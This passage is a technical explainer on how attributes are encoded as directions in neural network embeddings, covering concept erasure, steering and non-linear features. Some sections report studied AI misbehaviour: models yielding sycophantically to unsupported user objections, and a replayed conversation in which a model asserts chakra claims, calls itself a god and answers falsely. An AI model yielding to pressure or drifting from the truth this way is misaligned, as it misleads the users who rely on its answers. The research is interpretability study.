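Contrast directions cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with orthogonal encoding and a correlation of 0.5, the contrast directions were (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Subtracting the first direction's projection onto the second from the first leaves (0.6, -0.3), which lowers the second attribute by half as much as it raises the first. Subtracting the first direction's projection onto the second attribute's readout, (0, 1), instead leaves (1, 0), the first attribute's true encoding direction.

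### Editing generated faces

An early use of this remedy was in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, a method that edits a face by moving its latent code along a direction. The researchers generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a network trained on celebrity photographs, and scored their attributes with a separate classifier. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier to separate the latent codes of high-scoring and low-scoring faces, and used its weights as that attribute's direction.

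The cosines between these directions were close to the correlations between the attribute scores of the generated faces:

| Attributes | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Smile and gender | -0.10 | -0.08 |

The match is partly a result of how PGGAN's latent codes are sampled. They come from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix is the identity, so the cosine between two readouts equals the correlation between their scores, and an oblique angle in the network's own coordinates does express a correlation here. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) derive this equality in *InterFaceGAN*, an extended version of the work, and report that the correlations in the generated faces were close to those in the training photographs.

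Moving a latent code along the age direction tended to make the face male as well as older. After the researchers subtracted the age direction's projection onto the gender direction, moving along the corrected direction aged the face with little change in gender. Adding glasses changed both age and gender, so they subtracted the glasses direction's projection onto the plane spanned by the age and gender directions. Based on the cosines in the table, the corrected glasses direction still has a cosine of about 0.84 with the original. The evidence for these corrections is mostly example images.

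Editing one attribute can change a second more than editing the second changes the first, even though the cosine between their directions is the same either way. When Shen and colleagues edited 2,000 faces without the correction and scored them again, adding glasses raised the age score a lot, while raising the age barely changed the glasses score. Glasses were rare in PGGAN's faces, so a moderate shift towards glasses may often have been too weak to make them appear.

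The correction failed in one case with StyleGAN, a later network that converts each latent code into a second vector before it draws the image. In this second space, the directions for age and glasses were already almost orthogonal, so subtracting the projection had almost no effect, and making a face older could still add glasses. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* attributes this to an age direction that already includes glasses. Shen and colleagues add that the linear classifiers may have found inaccurate directions, since vectors in this space are not normally distributed.

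### Removing an attribute

Researchers also use projection to try to remove an attribute from every embedding, so that no later step can use it. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this to reduce gender bias in word vectors. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", then subtracted the component along it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of professions. In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that much of the gender information was still recoverable. Words with the same original bias still clustered together, and a classifier could tell male-biased words from female-biased ones.

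A direction estimated from a few pairs can miss part of the difference between two groups of words. If the groups differ on average by (1, 0.5) and we remove only the first coordinate, their second coordinates still differ by 0.5 on average.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the exact condition for removing an attribute from linear readouts. No linear readout can beat a constant guess if and only if the mean embedding is the same for every value of the attribute. The proof that equal means are enough has three steps:

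1. If the means are equal, any linear readout has the same average score in every group.
2. For squared error and other convex measures of error, replacing each item's score with its group's average cannot increase the average error.
3. These averages are all the same number, so a constant guess does at least as well as the readout.

For an attribute with two values, the edit must therefore send the contrast direction to zero. Of the many edits that do this, LEACE changes the embeddings least on average. It whitens the embeddings, projects out the contrast direction and undoes the whitening. The result is usually an oblique projection in the original coordinates.

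Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and variances of 4 and 1, and the contrast direction is (1, 1). An orthogonal projection subtracts 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 from both coordinates, while LEACE subtracts 0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2 from both. Both edits send (1, 1) to zero, but the average squared change to the embeddings is 2.5 for the orthogonal projection and 1.6 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same when the embeddings are centred and whitened.

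An older method repeatedly trained a probe and projected out its weights. In the language model BERT, 20 rounds of this removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After the 20 rounds, a classifier could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

### The cost of removing a correlated attribute

The guarantee holds exactly only for linear readouts on the data used to fit the edit. It holds approximately on new data, and it does not cover non-linear readouts or differences within subgroups. These limits matter most when the removed attribute is correlated with one we want to keep.

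Take the embedding (z1, z2) again, with a correlation of 0.5, and use LEACE to remove the second attribute. Its contrast direction is proportional to (0.5, 1), and the edit leaves a single number, z1 - 0.5·z2:

| Wanted attribute z1 | Removed attribute z2 | Share of items | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| +1 | -1 | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| -1 | +1 | 12.5% | -1.5 |
| -1 | -1 | 37.5% | -0.5 |

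The remaining value averages zero for both values of z2, so no linear readout can recover z2 from it. But its four possible values are all different, so a non-linear readout can recover z2 exactly. Among items with z1 = +1, even a linear readout can recover z2 by separating 0.5 from 1.5.

The edit also makes the wanted attribute harder to read. It reduces the distance on z1 between the two most common kinds of item from 2 to 1. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the edit lowers the chance that a positive item scores higher than a negative one from 92% to 83%.

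He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two attributes are correlated, no edit can keep a linear signal for the wanted one while blocking linear readouts of the other both overall and within each group defined by the wanted one. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, blocks linear readouts only within those groups. In the example, it would leave (z1, 0.5·z1), which contains no information about z2 beyond what z1 provides.

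They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the wanted attribute was a collapsed lung and the sensitive one was a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker with only the embeddings detected tubes less well than someone who guessed from the diagnosis alone. TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers of collapsed lungs had lost after LEACE, without making tubes much easier to detect within each diagnosis.

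Removing one attribute can have little effect on how well a classifier predicts a correlated one. When *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, the accuracy of a linear classifier of professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. This is consistent with the guarantee, which doesn't cover the differences between men and women within each profession that the gap measures.

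### Training for nearly orthogonal features

Miller and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by making all the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder nearly orthogonal. They took an autoencoder with 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B and continued its training with the loss

reconstruction error + λ·Σ (fi·fj)²

The sum runs over pairs of decoder vectors fi and fj, and λ sets the penalty's strength. To save computation, each training step used a random sample of 1,024 vectors. The researchers then froze the decoder and placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, so that all information had to pass through it. Finally, they fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical word problems.

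They also derived an upper bound on interference for a simplified model that reads each latent with its own decoder vector and converts the readings to output probabilities through a fixed matrix A. Suppose K of the N latents are active at random, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², and we raise one latent by δ. The average squared difference between the resulting probabilities and those of a model without interference is at most

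½·‖A‖²·(N - 1)·μ·(K·σ² + δ²)

where μ is the average squared cosine between different decoder vectors and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. This limit would be zero if all the vectors were orthogonal, but by the Welch bound, (N - 1)·μ is at least 27 for 65,536 latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the penalty can lower the limit but not bring it close to zero.

The penalty did not significantly change the fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics. To test interventions, the researchers found 12 latents that each represented a male first name. In 30 word problems, they switched off the latent for the name in the problem and switched on another, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the problems was similar.

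This is stronger evidence that the edits made the intended change than that they left everything else unchanged. Two measures of side effects improved only slightly under the strongest penalty. The overlap between the edited and original answers rose from 0.763 to 0.773, and the difference in the latents they used fell from 0.222 to 0.214. Two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures. The strongest penalty also left about a third fewer latents in use, so some of the improvement may come from storing fewer attributes. The test could not reveal interference between attributes that jointly determine an answer, because a person's name has no effect on the solution to a sum.

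### Separating pressure from evidence

A chatbot should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, but correct a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Training a model to improve one behaviour often made the other worse. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, it gave way 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking dataset, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often.

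The yielding direction is the model's average internal vector after an unsupported objection minus its average vector without any feedback. The updating direction is calculated the same way from messages with evidence. The average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. Some of this overlap probably reflects only the presence of a second message, because both directions compare a conversation that has one with a conversation that doesn't.

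They then subtracted from each direction its projection on the other, and steered the models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They tested 36 settings, combining four models, three places to intervene and three choices of direction (yielding, updating or both). They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not increase and updating improved, whether the evidence came as a reference note or the user presented it as their own view. The subtraction raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10.

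This is weak evidence for the correction, because the test had only 120 questions. In seven of the ten selective settings, at least one of the two improvements in updating came from a single question. The largest combined improvement, in Gemma 3, came from an uncorrected direction, which reduced yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points. Among the 12 settings that steered both behaviours, the number of selective ones stayed at one after the correction. This may be because, as in the example with u and w, correcting both directions does not change the direction of their equal-strength combination.

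### Interactions through later layers

Orthogonal directions at one layer can still affect each other in later layers. A linear step can change the angle between them, but adding one direction still moves the output by the same amount whatever the value of the other attribute. A non-linear step can make the effect of one attribute depend on the other. Suppose x1 and x2 are the readings along two orthogonal directions, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1):

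| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising x1 from 0 to 1 has no effect when x2 is 0 but raises the output by 1 when x2 is 1. Normalisation also links x1 and x2, because lengthening a vector along one direction and then rescaling it reduces its component along the other.

Such shared neurons may be common. On TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were in both sets. Making the two steering directions orthogonal at one layer does not stop both from activating the same neurons in later layers.

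*LEACE* notes that erasing an attribute at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer, so edits fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when applied together. The researchers instead worked from the first layer to the last, applying each edit before fitting the next. When they erased part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA this way, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. A similar method that ignored correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, while removing random directions had no effect.

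Two experiments from 2026 followed the effects of orthogonal directions through later layers to the output. Miller and colleagues swapped names, and the swaps, which had to pass through 13 more layers, worked more often with nearly orthogonal vectors. However, the researchers had fine-tuned those layers to work with the new vectors. In *Behavioral Couplings*, steering still produced a second behaviour after the researchers had removed the overlap in every layer. Non-linear steps could explain this result, but so could an inaccurate estimate of the second behaviour's direction.

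## Attributes that one direction cannot represent

Methods that steer or remove an attribute usually assume that it has one direction, and therefore that two attributes have one angle between them. Some attributes don't fit this assumption. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, which one direction cannot represent because a straight line does not return to its starting point.

### Days and months on a circle

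Suppose that moving from any day to the next added the same vector v to an embedding. Seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7·v would have to be zero, and so would v. With two orthogonal directions a1 and a2 of equal length, a model can instead place day k at

cos(2πk/7)·a1 + sin(2πk/7)·a2

Each step is then a turn of about 51 degrees around a circle, so the offset between neighbouring days turns by the same angle. The offset from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine of 0.62 with the offset from Tuesday to Wednesday, but -0.90 with the one from Thursday to Friday. "One day later" therefore has no single direction, and no single angle with any other attribute.

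*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when an attribute needs several dimensions. An attribute is reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Dog breeds are reducible because they are mutually exclusive, so each can have its own direction. A circle or sphere is not reducible, because the coordinates of its points depend on each other whichever orthogonal axes are used.

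Engels and colleagues looked for such attributes by grouping the decoder vectors of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and examining the part of the embeddings that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 groups on a combined score of irreducibility. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other examples that made sense to people.

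They also tested whether models use the circles to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle in the model's early layers and set the rest of that word's vector to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 of the questions about days and 10 of those about months, so having the circles does not mean a model can calculate with them.

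Cyclic attributes, such as the day of the week, only require a larger subspace. An embedding can still be a sum of one part per attribute, with the part for the weekday lying in a plane instead of on a line.

### Angles between planes

Two planes have two principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between a direction in each plane that is orthogonal to that plane's member of the first pair. If the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors that span one plane, and the columns of V are the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV, the factors by which this matrix scales space along its main axes.

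For example, let (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) span the first plane, and (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) the second. Then UᵀV has rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0), so the cosines are 0.6 and 0, and the principal angles are 53 and 90 degrees. The angle between a direction in the first plane and a direction in the second can be anything from 53 to 127 degrees. The attributes are fully orthogonal only if both principal angles are 90 degrees.

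Engels and colleagues extend superposition by proposing that models store many low-dimensional subspaces that are δ-orthogonal. This means that the cosine between any direction in one subspace and any direction in another is at most δ in absolute value. δ is therefore an upper bound on the cosine of the smallest principal angle between any two of the subspaces.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured the principal angle between the main direction for clock time and the plane of the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences that combined 22 clock times with all seven days, and found an angle of 88 degrees. This fits the claim that independent attributes have orthogonal directions, but it is weak evidence, because a random line in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with a given plane.

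### The gaps between the days

If the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the positions between them might represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a weekday's vector towards the previous day and "very late" towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

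The model then had to predict the hour at which a train leaves on a given day. Moving the day's vector halfway along the circle to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a late-to-early direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty about the day moved the vectors along the line from one of the two days towards the centre of the circle, so the gaps did not represent this uncertainty either.

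In web text, the vectors for a single weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, so the context mostly shifted all seven days by the same vector, as the additive model predicts.

Researchers concluded that the model they studied has seven separate states for the days of the week, arranged in a circle. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to attributes that vary continuously, such as colour.

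### Detecting presence and encoding a value

The month circle in autoencoders of word occurrences came from correlations between words, but similar shapes can form without correlated inputs. To explain them, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence coding from value coding. With presence coding, a linear classifier can detect whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. With value coding, a linear readout gives a number, such as a city's latitude.

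One network was trained to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Another learned the compass direction between pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities, with eight possible answers. Each pair appeared only once in the training and test data combined, so the inputs were not correlated.

Both tasks are easier with values. Subtracting coordinates gives the direction from one city to another. For the sums, a network can represent each number n as an angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, and use the identity

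cos(θ1 + θ2) = cos θ1·cos θ2 - sin θ1·sin θ2

An angle returns to its starting point after a full turn, just as the sum does after 113. The numbers did form circles in the trained network. In the other network, linear readouts fitted to some of the cities predicted the map positions of the remaining cities with an R² of 0.98.

Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the embeddings and measured the accuracy of the answers:

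| Part of the embedding kept | Sums | City directions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the value directions | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except the value directions | 3.1% | 22.4% |

The value directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but supported nearly all of the performance. Random guessing would score 0.9% on the sums and 12.5% on the cities.

The tasks relate the inputs to each other even though the inputs are uncorrelated. Denver and Boulder lie in the same direction from most other cities, so similar embeddings help the network give the same answers for both. Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing shapes that come from the task from those that correlations produce by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together.

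A larger subspace is enough to read such values, but scaling does not work as it does in the additive model, where a longer step along a direction means more of the attribute. Doubling a cosine of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. For this reason, Prieto and colleagues consider value coding a possible exception to linear representation.

### Distance along a curve

A representation manifold is a curve or curved surface in embedding space along which the value of an attribute changes gradually. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, show how distance along it can match distance in meaning. They assume that each value has its own vector of length one, and that for nearby values the cosine depends only on the distance d between the values. When d is small, the cosine is about 1 - c·d² for some positive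 constant c. The result follows in three steps:

1. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their cosine, which is about 2c·d².
2. The distance between the vectors is therefore about √(2c)·d.
3. Adding up many small steps shows that the length of the curve between two values is √(2c) times the distance between the values.

This holds however the curve bends, while the cosine between distant points can mislead. For example, suppose a model represents an angle θ, such as the time of year, by the vector (cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√2:

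| Difference in θ | Cosine between the vectors | Length along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.43 | 1.2 |
| 60° | -0.25 | 2.3 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| 180° | -1 | 7.0 |

Cosine similarity would make times of year 120 degrees apart in the yearly cycle seem more alike than times 60 degrees apart. The length along the curve gives the correct order.

Models may bend a curve into extra dimensions because this lets a linear readout pick out intermediate values. If an embedding encodes temperature z only along a straight line, a linear readout can only rise or fall with z. If it also encodes z², the readout can pick out mild temperatures. For z between 0 and 1, for instance, z - z² is highest at 0.5.

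Modell and colleagues tested the theory on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve but unevenly spaced. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on a logarithmic scale of how long before 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, each year was. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. The researchers adopted this scale after the even one had failed, so the correlation is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates, an ordinary yearly cycle gave a correlation of 0.97, while the evidence for colours was weaker.

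Other experiments tested whether models use the positions along such curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving internal vectors along curves for colour and temperature changed the model's descriptions smoothly. However, a smooth change in output is not conclusive evidence that the model uses these positions. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues saw fairly smooth changes when they moved the vectors at a point near the output, but abrupt steps between days when they moved them in an early layer.

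Two curves can also be related without being close to each other. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) compared words for water with numerical temperatures and found that language models arrange the two sets in matching ways. It concludes that this arrangement encodes the relation, without a specific direction linking each word to a temperature.

A subspace with more than one dimension can contain a curve, and the components for other attributes can still be added to it. But the angle between two points on the curve is a reliable measure of how they are related only when the points are close together.

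### Directions with thresholds

Many attributes are yes-or-no properties, and a direction alone does not determine which items have them. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, therefore gives each attribute a threshold. An item with embedding x has the attribute if x·r ≥ τ, where r is the readout direction and τ the threshold. The points that meet this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is an intersection of half-spaces. Birds of prey, for instance, are in both the half-space for flying and the one for hunting.

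Concepts ordered by inclusion form a lattice, in which any two have a meet and a join. The meet contains the items that have all the attributes of both concepts. The join is the narrowest concept that includes both.

Thresholds can represent the fact that one attribute implies another, but the angle between the attributes' directions cannot. Suppose daily temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees, "warm" means at least 20, and "hot" means at least 30. Both attributes have the same direction, so their cosine is 1. But every hot day is warm, while only half of the warm days are hot. The correlation between the attributes is 0.58, and changing a threshold would change it without changing the angle.

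Xiong shows that if no direction is a weighted sum of the others, moving the origin can set all the thresholds to zero. Every combination of attributes then has its own region of the space, so the half-spaces do not make any attribute imply another. Whether one attribute implies another depends on which regions contain embeddings. Moving the origin cannot set both thresholds to zero for warm and hot, because they share a direction but have different thresholds.

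To test the hypothesis, Xiong had GPT-4o list attributes for WordNet concepts in five domains and label which concepts had them. The animal set had 7,342 concepts and 100 attributes. Xiong then predicted the labels in three language models, using a direction and a threshold for each attribute. The F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections, were 78% to 83% for animals, plants and food. They were 70% to 75% for events and cognition, while random directions scored 45% to 50%. Xiong also predicted which concepts include others by comparing their scores on all the attributes, with F1 scores of 57% to 77%.

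These scores are better evidence than the existence of a lattice, because any table of items and yes-or-no attributes produces one. The evidence for meets is also mixed. The method ranked the correct answers higher than the baselines did, but its top results for the meet of horse and zebra included pony and stallion, which are not zebras. In such cases, the method seems to find similar concepts instead of their intersection.

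Each attribute with a threshold needs only one extra number, not a larger subspace. Xiong notes that cyclic attributes such as months may not fit the scheme, although a single half-space can still separate neighbouring days such as Saturday and Sunday from the rest of the week.

### Differences that disagree with their average

A contrast direction can also hide variation between items. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of questions about behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, it took the model's internal vector after the answer with the behaviour and subtracted the vector after the answer without it. It averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector, and measured their agreement by their average cosine with that vector.

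Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and for those whose steering direction better separated the two kinds of answer. For some behaviours, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many questions.

Suppose the difference is (1, 0) for three quarters of the questions and (-1, 0) for the rest, and that the behaviour increases along each question's own difference. The average difference is (0.5, 0), and the mean cosine between it and the individual differences is 0.5. Steering along the average shifts the behaviour the wrong way on a quarter of the questions. If every difference were instead at 60 degrees to the average, the mean cosine would also be 0.5, but steering would shift the behaviour the right way on every question. The spread of the cosines is therefore more informative than their mean.

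When an attribute's difference vectors point in different directions, another attribute's direction makes a different angle with each of them, and its angle with their average may not be close to any of those angles. A steering vector's direction also depends on how the training prompts are worded. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well.

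The study concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours, but low agreement does not show what would work better. The differences could lie in a plane or other small subspace, depend on the question in a more complicated way, or share one direction but also contain a lot of unrelated variation.

### Directions during a conversation

The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. An earlier probe's readings had reversed when the prompt declared an "opposite day" on which the model should give wrong answers, so they included such prompts in the training data to find a direction for truth itself instead of expected behaviour.

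The researchers then replayed conversations written in advance. In one, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it began scoring false answers about chakras higher than true ones. The model's own accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions and from 99% to 95% on general facts.

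Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the readings follow the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The switching was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. The study covered only a few conversations.

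The direction still worked for general facts, so it may have stayed fixed. It may represent what the current role treats as true. Suppose t is +1 for true answers and -1 for false ones, r is +1 if the role accepts the facts and -1 if it rejects them, and the direction encodes t·r. If both roles are equally common and independent of t, then t is uncorrelated with both r and t·r, so no linear readout of the two could recover t, even if a second direction encoded r. A non-linear readout could recover t by multiplying r and t·r.

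A larger subspace would be enough if the model also encoded t along a separate direction. Training on opposite-day prompts was meant to find such a direction, but the one it produced still failed in the longer conversations. Steering was also unreliable, because adding the same vector sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The simple picture fails in these cases because the value along a fixed direction has no consistent meaning and adding that direction has no consistent effect.
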